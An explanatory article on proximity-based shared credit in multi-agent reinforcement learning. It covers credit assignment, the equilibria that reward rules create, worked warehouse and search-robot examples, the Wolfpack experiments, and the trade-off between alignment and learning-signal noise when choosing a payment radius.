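# Paying Every Agent Near a Success: Proximity-Based Shared Credit and Its Unintended Incentives in Multi-Agent Training

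## How a team of learning agents is rewarded

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to warehouse robots, video games and automated driving, and more recently to groups of language models that work on one task. During training, software gives each agent a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. When the team succeeds at something, a rule is needed to decide which agents to reward. Proximity-based shared credit, or proximity credit, rewards every agent within a set distance of the success. Most of the terms needed to evaluate this rule come from reinforcement learning with a single agent.

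### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is anything that receives information about its environment and chooses among actions. For example, four robots might search a collapsed building for survivors, each controlled by a separate agent. Each agent might receive a camera image and a map of the rooms its robot has covered, then choose to drive forward, turn, or send a message. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, usually by giving each available action a probability. In most current systems, a neural network computes those probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters.

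The reward is a single number that arrives after each action. In a search, nearly all of these numbers are zero, since a robot may drive for several minutes before anything happens. Training therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one complete run of the task). Designers commonly shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

u = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

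With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.6 now. In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) note that the same γ can also describe a robot whose battery fails with probability 0.05 after every step.

For several agents the usual model is the Markov game, which game theorists know as the stochastic game and which goes back to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. It has these parts:

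- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment (where the robots are, where the survivors are, which doors are open);
- for each agent, a set of actions;
- for each agent, a reward function;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted;
- a probability for each possible starting state.

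In each round, all agents observe the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The combined choice, called the joint action, moves the environment to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state and the rewards depend only on the current state and joint action, not on how the game reached that state.

Under this definition, each agent has its own reward function, so a designer with four robots has four functions to write, and they can differ. Each function takes the whole joint action as input, so one robot's reward can go up because of something another robot did.

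Real robots do not see the full state. A robot behind a wall has only the data its sensors have collected so far. A more general version of the model therefore lets each agent's policy use that agent's own history of observations. The reward functions stay the same.

### How training changes a policy

Many of the algorithms in use belong to the policy-gradient family. Such a method runs the current policy, records which actions the agent took and what return followed, and then shifts the policy's parameters θ a little. For an action a in state s, the shift is

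Δθ = α · (u − b(s)) · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The step size α is a small constant. The term in brackets is the return u, counted from that action onward, minus a baseline b(s), an estimate of the return the agent usually gets from that state. The action becomes more likely when this difference is positive and less likely when it is negative.

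Suppose a robot at a junction turns left or right with probability 0.5 each, and its return from there averages 0.25. Its action probabilities come from the common softmax formula, which converts a numerical preference for each action into probabilities. The step size is 1, which is large, for illustration. If the robot turns left and the return is 1, one update raises the probability of a left turn from 0.50 to about 0.68. A return of 0 would have lowered it to about 0.44.

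Returns vary widely between episodes because they depend on every chance event and every choice along the way. Albrecht and colleagues show that subtracting a baseline makes the updates vary less without changing their average direction. An action's advantage is the difference between its expected return and the expected return of following the policy. A widely used group of methods trains a second network to estimate this advantage.

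The formula has no term for cause. It multiplies a direction by a number, which may be high because of what the robot did, what a teammate did two floors up, or luck. A single lucky coincidence strengthens whatever action came before it. Such coincidences tend to cancel out over many episodes, but a regular connection between an action and the agent's reward does not, whether or not the designer intended it.

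### The team's result and the agents' rewards

The designer of the search team wants the robots to find as many survivors as possible, as early as possible. We call this the team's result, G. Each robot i trains on its own reward, rᵢ, which is a separate quantity. The subject of shared credit is the gap between rᵢ and G.

*Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a version of the Markov game in which every agent receives individual rewards, but the goal is to maximise the sum of all agents' rewards over the whole episode. The paper contrasts this with a "greedy" case, in which each agent maximises only its own return. Under the group goal, an agent should sometimes give up some of its own reward so that the others gain more. The sum is a convenient measure of the team's result for that problem, but a designer can equally well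 define G however the task requires first, and then decide how to reward each agent.

The designer can give the robots whatever rewards produce a good team. Unlike wages, these rewards don't have to fit a budget unless the designer imposes one. They exist to shape the robots' policies, and once training ends, the robots can run those policies without rewards.

Ways of rewarding a team of learning agents range from individual rewards to team rewards. An individual reward depends on what the agent itself accomplished, while a team reward gives every agent the same number, the team's result. Albrecht and colleagues describe both for a warehouse with a hundred robots. With individual rewards, a robot earns a positive reward when it completes an order. With a team reward, all hundred earn one whenever any robot completes an order. Idle agents receive the team reward too. In MATE, a simulator in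 which one team carries cargo to warehouses, the rules in MATE's *Reward Structure* give an agent that does nothing the same reward as the teammate whose work earned it.

Many reward rules fall between the two. In level-based foraging, a grid game that researchers often use for tests, robots collect items that may be too heavy for one robot. Each robot and each item has a level, and a group next to an item can lift it if the robots' levels add up to at least the item's. One version of the game pays every robot +1 for any item collected. The version in the software that accompanies the textbook has the same grid, items and lifting rule, but pays only the robots that took part in the lift. Albrecht and colleagues observe that this rule gives the robots a reason to reach items before their teammates do, while some items still require them to work together.

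### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much to reward each agent, or each action, for a team's result. A lone agent faces part of this problem. If a robot finds a survivor after four hundred moves, the reward arrives only at the end, although most of those moves did not matter, and the robot must work out which ones did. A team must also work out which agents' moves mattered.

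In one example from the foraging game, three robots stand around an item and all try to collect it. The two on the right are strong enough together to lift it, though neither could alone. The one on the left is too weak to make any difference. The item comes up, and all three receive +1. A person who knows the rules can see who contributed, but a learning algorithm has only the states, the actions and the +1. To separate the contributions, it would have to learn from many such episodes how levels and positions determine whether a lift succeeds. Until it does, the updates can keep reinforcing the left robot's useless attempt and the moves that led to it.

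Such confusion is worst under a team reward, because every agent receives the same number. *QLLM* (2025), which studies teams that share one reward and see only part of their surroundings, treats attributing individual contributions as its central problem. But rewarding agents separately does not remove the problem. If only the two robots on the right receive +1, each of them still has to learn that its partner was necessary and that the third robot was not. The problem grows with the size of the team, because each additional agent is another possible cause of any reward.

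Poor credit assignment adds noise to the policy-gradient update. A robot's return now depends on the choices of three other robots as well as its own, so any one return is weaker evidence about any one action. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* derives the link between credit assignment and this noise mathematically for policy-gradient methods.

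Credit assignment has recently become a practical problem for language models. A model that writes and tests code may take dozens of turns before anyone can tell whether the job succeeded, and a single judgment at the end has to serve as feedback for every turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work on this problem from January 2024 to the end of July 2026 and counts 56 methods whose main purpose is to assign credit, only four of which it classes as multi-agent.

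### Equilibrium

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so "the best policy" is no longer well defined. Game theory instead uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random.

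An equilibrium can leave every agent worse off than another outcome would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook case, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives −1; if both defect, each receives −3; if only one defects, it receives 0 and the other receives −5. Defecting gives an agent a higher reward whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though it totals −6 and mutual cooperation totals −2.

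If each agent instead receives the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation gives each agent −2, a lone defection gives each −5, and mutual defection gives each −6. A defector now does better by switching to cooperation, whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is mutual cooperation, which is the outcome the designer would want. The equilibrium depends on the rewards the agents train on, so a designer can change it by changing the rewards, even when the available actions stay the same.

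Equilibria may not predict what a trained team will do, because a game can have several and learning may not reach any of them. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters receive 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter receives 0 and the other receives 3. Both outcomes in which the hunters choose the same prey are equilibria. Albrecht and colleagues explain that independent learners can drift to the poorer one, hunting hares, because the partner acts almost at random early in training, so hunting the stag often yields nothing while hunting hares always yields at least 2. Learning may also fail to reach any equilibrium, because every agent is adapting to teammates who are themselves changing. The known proofs of convergence cover only restricted kinds of game, in some cases just those with two agents and two actions each. A designer can therefore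 use equilibria to see which way the incentives push, but needs experiments to find out what a particular training run does.

### Four robots, one survivor

In the collapsed building, the first robot enters a room in the east wing and detects a survivor. The second is in the same room, three metres away, scanning the opposite corner. The third has spent the last twenty minutes searching the west wing and has found it empty. The fourth has stood at the entrance since the search began. The designer values the find at 1 and must decide which robots to reward.

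One way to reward a team is to credit only the agent that finds a target first. InstaDeep's *Search & Rescue*, a simulated search task, rewards an agent for locating a target that no agent has located before. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents in this task that discover a target at the same moment split the +1 reward evenly, so the total reward stays constant.

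There is also a good case for rewarding all four. The designer wants survivors found and doesn't much care which robot finds them, and rewarding only the finder would give the third robot nothing for a search that narrowed down where the survivor could be. Someone who thinks the fourth robot's share is absurd might prefer proximity credit, which would reward the first and second, on the grounds that searches often take more than one robot and position is easy to measure. The designer could instead use difference rewards, which are based on what the team would have lost without each robot.

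Designers can even choose which event triggers the reward. In the search-and-rescue task of *DC-Ada* (2026), which also uses four robots, a victim counts as found when a robot comes within a detection radius and as rescued when a robot comes within a smaller radius. The task rewards both events, and different robots can trigger them.

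## What it means to pay every agent near a success

A designer who chooses proximity credit has two settings to decide: how close an agent must be, and how much each nearby agent receives. Let ρ be the payment radius, V the value of the success, and dᵢ agent i's distance from the success at the moment it happens. Let k be the number of agents inside the radius, counting agent i if it is one of them. For that success, agent i receives

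rᵢ = s(k) if dᵢ ≤ ρ, and rᵢ = 0 if dᵢ > ρ

where the function s sets the payment per agent. In an episode with several successes, an agent collects one payment for each success that it was near. The agent's own actions do not appear in the formula. They matter only through where the agent ends up and whether the success happens at all.

*ARBoids* (2025) uses a rule of this kind to train unmanned boats that defend a target against an attacker. When one boat captures the attacker, any teammate within four times the capture distance counts as having assisted and receives a helper reward of 50.

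### Three forms of payment

Under full payment, s(k) = V, so each nearby agent receives the whole value of the success. Under an equal split, s(k) = V/k. A designer can also choose a bonus that grows with k, for example s(k) = kV. With V = 1, the rewards are:

| Agents inside the radius | Full payment: each (total) | Equal split: each (total) | Bonus of kV: each (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
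| 2 | 1 (2) | 0.50 (1) | 2 (4) |
| 3 | 1 (3) | 0.33 (1) | 3 (9) |
| 4 | 1 (4) | 0.25 (1) | 4 (16) |

The forms differ in how rewards change when one more agent joins k agents already there. Under full payment, the newcomer gains V and nobody loses anything. Under an equal split, the newcomer gains V/(k + 1), while each of the others drops from V/k to V/(k + 1), a loss of V/(k(k + 1)). Those k losses add up to V/(k + 1), so the newcomer's whole share comes out of its teammates' rewards. Under the growing bonus, the newcomer receives (k + 1)V and raises each teammate's reward by V. Crowding starts because, in all three cases, the newcomer gains by arriving whether or not it helps.

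*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) trains a single agent, the learner, to cooperate with teammates it has not trained with. In a hunting game on a 10 × 10 grid, the learner's bonus for a capture grows with the number of hunters next to the prey. A capture requires at least two. If the learner is one of them, it receives twice the number of hunters there, or 4 for two hunters and 6 for three. The third hunter adds 2 to the learner's reward even though two were enough for the capture. The learner loses 0.5 if it is the only hunter next to the prey.

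Changing the payment radius can turn proximity credit into either the individual or the team reward described earlier. If the radius is so small that it contains only the agent touching the target, the rule becomes an individual reward. If the radius is unlimited, it contains every agent at every success. Suppose an episode contains successes worth V₁, V₂, …, V_M, and the team's result, G, is their sum. Under full payment, every agent then receives V₁ + V₂ + … + V_M = G, which is the team reward. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this limiting case, giving all the pursuing drones the catch reward when one of them catches the target in its net.

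With an unlimited radius, the choice between the three forms of reward makes little difference. In a team of fixed size n, k always equals n, so an equal split gives each agent G/n and the bonus of kV gives each agent nG. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the size of the training updates but not which policies earn the most reward. The choice matters when some agents are inside the radius and others are outside.

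### Approaching a target and contributing to a success

Designers often give agents small extra rewards for moving towards a target, a practice called reward shaping. It is easy to confuse with proximity credit because both involve distance. Agents receive shaping rewards as they approach, whether or not the team ever succeeds, but they receive proximity credit only when the team succeeds. For example, an agent that hovers beside a target can collect shaping rewards, but it gets no proximity credit until an agent catches the target.

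Many systems combine a reward for coming within a set distance of the target with a per-step reward or penalty based on distance. In *M2GRPO* (2026), which trains underwater robots to pursue an evader, a robot receives a reward of 12 when its distance to the evader falls below the capture threshold. On every step it also loses 0.35 times that distance. A robot two units away loses 0.7 per step, so after 18 steps at that distance its losses exceed the capture reward.

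The boats in *ARBoids* have a shaping reward that is harder to exploit. It uses a potential Φ, a score for how favourable the current state is. On each step while a boat is fairly close to the attacker, the boat receives a reward of Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). As long as this term is active, the intermediate scores cancel and the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so moving back and forth gains nothing. The helper reward of 50 is a separate term, so a designer could remove either one and keep the other.

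In *Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL*, Utke, Houssineau and Montana (2024) removed the extra rewards for being close to prey from a version of the hunting game with three predators and two prey. They kept the capture rewards, which depend on the size of the pack. They judged that this change made the learning signal much weaker. The proximity rewards had guided untrained predators to the prey, whereas the capture rewards provided no useful signal until captures began.

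A reward for contribution depends on whether the agent helped bring about the success, which its distance from the success cannot establish. Sometimes the rules of a task make proximity and contribution coincide. In the pursuit game of *SCoUT* (2026), played with teams of 20 to 100 pursuers, an evader disappears only when pursuers occupy every open cell next to it, and the catchers then receive a reward of 5. With one pursuer per cell, each closes off an escape route, so every agent at the catch contributed to it.

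Some designs consider contribution as well as distance. *Less is More* (2026) trains pursuing drones that cannot communicate. A drone more than 60 metres from a capture gets no share of the credit, and inside that limit its share depends on how it was closing in on the target. If fewer than half of the surviving pursuers are closing in, the collective bonus shrinks in proportion. The rule is meant to stop free-riding, and it does exclude a drone that loiters nearby. But movement is an imperfect measure of contribution. A drone that rushes in after the outcome is settled would score well, and one that holds still to block an escape route would score badly.

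One task in *HIVEX* (Siedler, 2025), a set of simulated environmental tasks, links rewards more directly to the help an agent gives. Nine agents run watchtowers during a wildfire and can pass resources to neighbouring towers. Part of an agent's reward is its neighbours' performance, weighted by the resources it sent them, so an agent that sends nothing earns nothing from this part. In the suite's aerial firefighting task, by contrast, the agents receive a reward of 10 when the fire across the island is out, even if it burned out on its own.

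### Nearness in time, in a network and in a transcript

The distance in the definition can be measured in time instead of space, as in Coop Mining, a game in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). A player can mine iron ore alone for a reward of 1. Gold ore requires exactly two players to mine the same piece within three time steps, and each of them then receives 8. After the first player strikes the gold ore, it flashes to show that a partner can join. If nobody joins in time, or too many players do, the ore reverts to its normal state and nobody receives anything. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) also uses the game, and its agents have to find a partner who is usually outside their field of view before they can mine gold together.

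In a network, distance can mean the number of links between two agents. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019) assigns an agent to the traffic lights at each intersection. An agent's reward is the sum of all the intersections' local rewards, each multiplied by α^d, where d is the number of road links separating that intersection from its own:

r̃ᵢ = Σⱼ α^d(i,j) rⱼ

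With α = 0, only the agent's own intersection counts, and with α = 1 every agent receives the network's total. The experiments used α = 0.75, so a neighbouring intersection counts for 0.75, one two links away for about 0.56, and one three links away for about 0.42. Proximity credit here fades with distance instead of stopping at a radius. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (2020) applies the same kind of discount to networked systems in general, a class that includes wireless networks and power grids. *Independent Reinforcement Learning for Weakly Cooperative Multiagent Traffic Control Problem* (2021) uses a sharp limit instead. Each agent's reward depends on the average number of vehicles waiting at its own intersection and the adjacent ones, so traffic farther away has no direct effect.

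Language models that work as a team often write into a shared transcript, so a designer could measure distance in messages. The designer might reward every model that posted within the ten messages before a correct answer, or every model that posted at all, which amounts to using a very large radius. The formula is the same in each of these settings except for what dᵢ measures.

### Four test cases

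Suppose a cart has broken loose in a warehouse and a team of robots must stop it. Two robots can hold it between them. They catch it, a success worth 1, and the payment radius is 10 metres. Four other robots are in the building:

- A scout located the cart ten minutes earlier, reported its position and went on to search another hall. It is now 60 metres away.
- A blocker has parked across the only other exit, 40 metres away. The cart turned back when it found the exit closed.
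- A passer-by is carrying a box along the next aisle, 4 metres away, and has nothing to do with the chase.
- A third helper has also taken hold of the cart, although two were enough.

Four robots are inside the radius: the two needed for the catch, the passer-by and the third helper. Under full payment, each receives 1. Under an equal split, each receives 0.25, so half the reward goes to the passer-by and the third helper. With a bonus of kV, each receives 4, twice what each of the two needed robots would have received if the others had stayed away. The scout and the blocker receive nothing under any of the three forms.

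| Robot | Helped to cause the success? | Inside the radius? | Reward under full payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | Yes | No | 0 |
| Blocker | Yes | No | 0 |
| Passer-by | No | Yes | 1 |
| Third helper | Took part, but two were enough | Yes | 1 |

Changing the radius cannot fix this. The designer would need a radius of at least 40 metres to reward the blocker, but less than 4 metres to exclude the passer-by. The designer could instead reward every robot that had been near the cart in the previous ten minutes. The scout would then get its share, but so would any robot that had happened to drive past.

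These errors matter because the robots train on their rewards. A scout that reports a target and leaves receives nothing from the capture, while one that waits beside the target is rewarded, so training pushes scouts towards waiting. Waiting may be harmless if the team has nothing else to find, but it can be a problem if another hall still needs searching. The blocker earns 0 from guarding the exit whether or not the team succeeds, so it loses no reward by leaving to join the chase, even if the cart then escapes.

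The third helper is the hardest to judge. Any two of the three robots holding the cart can hold it without the other, so no single robot was necessary. This is a problem for rewards based on what the team would have lost without each agent. The rules of the task also affect whether an extra helper is useless or harmful. In Coop Mining, a third miner can cancel the success for everyone, and then no agent receives a reward that requires a success. In the warehouse, the extra robot doesn't harm the catch, though it might have been doing something useful elsewhere.

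### Why designers use it

Proximity credit takes very little computation. For each success, software measures each agent's distance from it, counts how many agents fall within the radius, and looks up the reward. A simulator already stores every agent's position, and many real robots track their own. Rewarding agents for their contribution requires estimating what would have happened without each one, so a team of a hundred may need a hundred estimates.

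The scheme also works with local information. A robot that finds a survivor could send a short-range radio signal, and every robot that received it could record a reward of V without information about the rest of the team. An equal split would also require a count of the robots in range. In traffic control, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* assumes that each agent communicates only with its neighbours, since information from the whole city would arrive too late for real-time decisions. Offline training could still use a citywide reward, but an agent with data from a few streets could not easily predict it. A reward weighted towards those streets is closer to what the agent can observe. *Less is More* similarly sets its limit at 60 metres, the range at which its drones can observe reliably.

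This argument is sound only where an agent's influence fades with distance. *Independent Reinforcement Learning for Weakly Cooperative Multiagent Traffic Control Problem* justifies its sharp limit on the grounds that congestion at an intersection usually depends on the lights there and at adjacent intersections, and that rewards from farther away can interfere with learning. But in the search of the collapsed building, a report that the west wing is empty is useful to every robot, however far away.

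The case for sharing credit is strongest in tasks that need several agents at once. If two robots must lift a beam together and only the one whose gripper registers the lift is rewarded, its partner is not reinforced for helping. Proximity credit rewards both, even the first time they succeed by accident. *Melting Pot 2.0* compares Coop Mining to the Stag Hunt, where iron is the safe choice and gold requires a partner. Iron gives a reward of 1, and gold gives 8 to each of the two miners. If an attempt at gold took no longer than mining a piece of iron, gold would be the better choice once a partner joined in more than one attempt in eight. If only one of the two miners received the 8, the other would do better to go back to iron.

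### Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, varied the radius and the reward of a proximity rule in a game called Wolfpack. Two wolf agents chase a prey around a grid in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each wolf sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf inside a diamond-shaped region around the prey receives a reward. A lone wolf in the region receives r_lone, and if both are inside, each receives r_team. The idea is that two wolves can guard a carcass against scavengers better than one.

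In the notation above, s(1) = r_lone and s(2) = r_team, a bonus that grows with k. Leibo and colleagues describe the reward as proportional to the number of wolves in the region, which would fix r_team at twice r_lone. But in their experiments they varied both the ratio r_team/r_lone and the radius.

The wolves learned with deep Q-networks, which work differently from policy gradients. Each wolf has a neural network that estimates Q(o, a), the discounted return to expect from taking action a after observation o. Training moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the best next action:

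Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here o′ is the next observation, the maximum is taken over the next actions a′, and α is a step size. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, and γ was normally 0.99. At the start of training, the wolves acted entirely at random. The share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten, and the rest of the time each wolf took the action with the highest estimate. Each wolf learned independently, treating the other as part of the environment.

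Suppose a wolf has reached the prey while its partner is still outside the region, with r_lone = 1 and r_team = 2. Touching the prey now brings a reward of 1. Waiting t steps for the partner brings a discounted reward of 2 × 0.99^t, which is greater than 1 for any wait of up to 68 steps. This calculation leaves out the chance that the prey escapes and the later hunts that waiting delays, but it explains how a wolf with no concern for its partner could learn to wait.

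The average number of wolves per capture rose with both the group bonus and the radius. Leibo and colleagues interpret both results as signs of more cooperation. The result for the bonus is clearer because, if the count includes every wolf inside the region, as the reward does, a larger region will include more wolves even when their behaviour has not changed.

The wolves developed two styles of joint hunting. In one, they found each other first and then went after the prey together. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it. Both styles earn the bonus, because the reward rule requires only that two wolves be in the region at the moment of capture.

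Leibo and colleagues also classified the game the wolves were playing. They treated policies trained with a large radius and bonus as cooperative, and those trained with a small radius and bonus as defecting. They paired these policies and averaged their rewards over episodes. Two cooperative policies each receive R, and two defecting policies each receive P. In a mixed pair, the cooperator receives S and the defector T. The game counts as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if there is also a motive to defect. That motive can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator earns more reward than cooperating with it (T > R), or fear, when defecting is the safer response to a defector (P > S).

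A Stag Hunt has only the fear, Chicken has only the greed, and a Prisoner's Dilemma has both. In the paper's example of Chicken, two cooperators receive 3 each, a lone defector receives 4 and leaves its partner with 1, and two defectors receive 0 each. Wolfpack produced all three kinds of game, depending on the radius and the bonus, so giving agents extra reward for being together did not always remove the conflict between individual and joint interests.

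Larger networks led to fewer lone captures in Wolfpack but more aggression in Gathering, a companion game in which two agents compete for apples and can temporarily knock each other out. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which policy is harder to learn. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because a wolf must adjust to its partner's position, whereas in Gathering the aggressive policy is harder. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for DeepMind, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) conclude that a greater capacity for complex strategies can make agents more or less cooperative, depending on the task. Training from a larger store of past experience also reduced lone hunting in Wolfpack, while a higher γ increased it. The effect of γ is harder to explain, because a higher γ makes a delayed joint capture worth more but also puts more weight on the later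 hunts that waiting postpones.

The experimenters deliberately rewarded joint captures more by setting r_team above r_lone. The rise in wolves per capture is good evidence that learning agents follow such an incentive, but it doesn't show whether the incentive is a mistake. That depends on the team's result, G, which the experiment did not define separately from the rewards. Suppose two wolves hunting far apart can catch one prey each in the time that a joint hunt takes to catch one, with r_lone = 1 and r_team = 3. Each wolf receives 1 by hunting separately and 3 by hunting together, so they will tend to learn to hunt together. This is the right policy if a shared capture really is worth 6 to the pack, but it halves the catch if the designer only wants as many prey as possible.

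## How widely to share: alignment against a clear learning signal

Sharing reward too narrowly teaches agents the wrong behavior. If the whole team shared the reward in Wolfpack, for example, the wolves would have no reason to hunt together when that halves the catch. But in a large team, each agent affects the team's result so little that it learns slowly from a team-wide reward.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, treat the choice of rewards as an inverse problem. The designer starts with the result the system should achieve and looks for individual rewards that will lead learning agents to it, whereas economists and biologists usually start with what individuals pursue and work out what the whole system will do. Wolpert and Tumer's line of work evaluates a reward rule by two properties, factoredness and learnability, or, more plainly, alignment and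 sensitivity.

### Measuring alignment and sensitivity

A reward rule is aligned if an agent's reward rises exactly when its own change of action raises the team's result, G. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, turn this into a matter of degree. Let z describe what all the agents are doing, and let z′ differ from z only in what agent i does. The degree of alignment at z is the fraction of the alternatives z′ for which

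(rᵢ(z) − rᵢ(z′)) · (G(z) − G(z′)) > 0

The product is positive when the agent's reward and the team's result move in the same direction. Under a team reward, rᵢ = G, so the product is a square and the degree is 1, as long as changes that don't affect G aren't counted.

Sensitivity compares an agent's influence on its own reward with everyone else's influence on it. Here z′ is a situation in which all the agents may act differently:

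sensitivity = |change in rᵢ if only agent i switches to z′| ÷ |change in rᵢ if all the others switch and agent i does not|

Agogino and Tumer average this ratio over many alternatives z′ and liken it to a signal-to-noise ratio.

In a simple example, 100 traffic lights sit on a 10 × 10 grid of streets, each with its own agent. Every light has a good setting, which earns 1 at its own junction, and a bad one, which earns 0. For now, no light affects any other junction. G is the sum of the rewards at all the junctions. Under full payment with a payment radius of one link, the agent at a light away from the edge of the grid receives the rewards from its own junction and the four next to it.

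Suppose every light uses the good setting in z and the bad one in z′. Switching one light changes its own reward by 1 under all three rules. Switching the other 99 changes a team reward by 99 and proximity credit by 4, but leaves an individual reward unchanged. Sensitivity is therefore 1/99 for the team reward, 1/4 for proximity credit and infinite for the individual reward.

All three rules are fully aligned in this city, but this is a special case in which no light can do harm or good elsewhere. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out that a team cannot in general have full alignment and infinite sensitivity for all its agents at once, and Agogino and Tumer observe that rewards high in one tend to be low in the other.

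### What a wider share costs in noise

Low sensitivity means that an agent needs more experience to find out which of its actions are good. Suppose each of N agents produces a reward that varies from episode to episode with variance σ², independently of the others. One agent has two actions, and the better one adds δ to its reward on average. If the agent receives the sum of all N rewards, their variances add up, so it sees noise of variance Nσ² around its own effect. After m tries of each action, the difference between the two averages has variance 2Nσ²/m. For δ to be at least two standard errors,

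δ ≥ 2√(2Nσ²/m), so m ≥ 8Nσ²/δ²

The number of tries grows in proportion to N. If the agent receives only the rewards of k agents inside a radius, k takes the place of N. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the 100 traffic lights need:

| Reward | Junctions counted | Sensitivity in the example | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | infinite | 32 |
| Proximity credit, radius of one link | 5 | 1/4 | 160 |
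| Team | 100 | 1/99 | 3,200 |

All the lights can learn from the same episodes, and each tries one setting per episode. Comparing two settings takes 6,400 episodes with the team reward and 320 with proximity credit, a twentieth as many.

Rewarding agents with the average instead of the sum doesn't help, because it shrinks both the noise and the effect of the agent's own action to a hundredth of their size. The same is true of an equal split, as long as the number of agents inside the radius doesn't change. A good baseline helps because σ² then includes only the variation that the baseline fails to predict.

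*Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* makes the corresponding argument for policy gradients. Under a team objective, an agent's update contains a sum of advantages, one for each agent whose future reward its action might affect. The variance of the update depends on the variance of each term and on the covariances between them. If the terms are independent, it grows linearly with team size. The paper describes its upper bound, which allows for correlation, as roughly linear too, but if each of the N terms has variance σ², the bound is N²σ², which is quadratic. Rain that slows traffic at every junction at once comes close to this worst case, although a baseline that accounts for the weather would remove much of the variance.

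A cleverer algorithm could get by with fewer tries than this simple comparison of averages. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that there is a limit. In their construction, each of n agents has one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0, and chance decides which is which. The learning algorithm sees only the team's average, which can take just n + 1 values. After m trials there are at most (n + 1)^m possible records of what happened, so the algorithm can arrive at no more than that many policies. Unless m is large enough, those are too few to include a good policy for most of the 2ⁿ problems that chance might have set. The condition is

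m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

For 100 agents, this limit is only 7 trials, far below the 6,400 episodes above, so it matters little in small teams. For 100,000 traffic lights with one trial a day, it is about 2,800 days.

Bagnell and Ng show that with local rewards, the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of the number of agents, n. Each trial provides separate evidence about every agent, and a larger team needs only a little extra data to keep the chance of a mistake by any agent low. The result assumes that each agent directly influences only a few known neighbours and that exploration covers every local situation often enough.

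The algorithm in the proof uses local rewards to build a model of every neighbourhood, then picks the policy with the highest predicted total reward for the whole team, so the proof doesn't quite show that agents should be rewarded locally. Bagnell and Ng also tested agents that trained only on their own local rewards, using a ring of computers in which one failure makes a neighbour's failure more likely. These agents learned much faster than agents trained on the global reward, but had no guarantee of reaching the best cooperative policy.

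### What a small radius leaves out

A smaller radius reduces noise without distorting the credit only if the agent has no effect outside that radius. Suppose a light can hold its green phase longer. This raises the reward at its own junction by 3 and lowers the rewards at the four adjacent junctions by 1 in total. The released traffic piles up two links away, lowering the rewards there by 4 in total, so the city's total reward falls by 2. The light's individual reward rises by 3 and its proximity credit, with a radius of one link, rises by 2, so either rule would train it to make traffic worse. A radius of two links takes in 13 junctions and gives the correct −2, but needs 2.6 times as many tries as a radius of one.

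Let Δ_in be the total change an action causes inside the radius and Δ_out the change outside it. Proximity credit moves in the same direction as G only if Δ_in and Δ_in + Δ_out have the same sign. A designer can ignore distant effects when they are small compared with local ones, but not when they outweigh them.

The effects reach farther the longer they have to spread. Bagnell and Ng use the term "radius of influence" for the largest number of agents within t links of any one agent. On a large street grid, this is 13 agents after two steps and 85 after six. Over a long episode, a fully aligned radius could therefore cover most of a city, even if the distant effects are faint.

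The fading weights used in traffic control are a compromise: they multiply the reward of a junction d links away by α^d. On a large grid with α = 0.75 and independent rewards, the weighted sum is about as noisy as the sum of 12.8 full rewards. That is almost the same noise as sharing full rewards within two links, but the fading weights still give some weight to trouble farther away.

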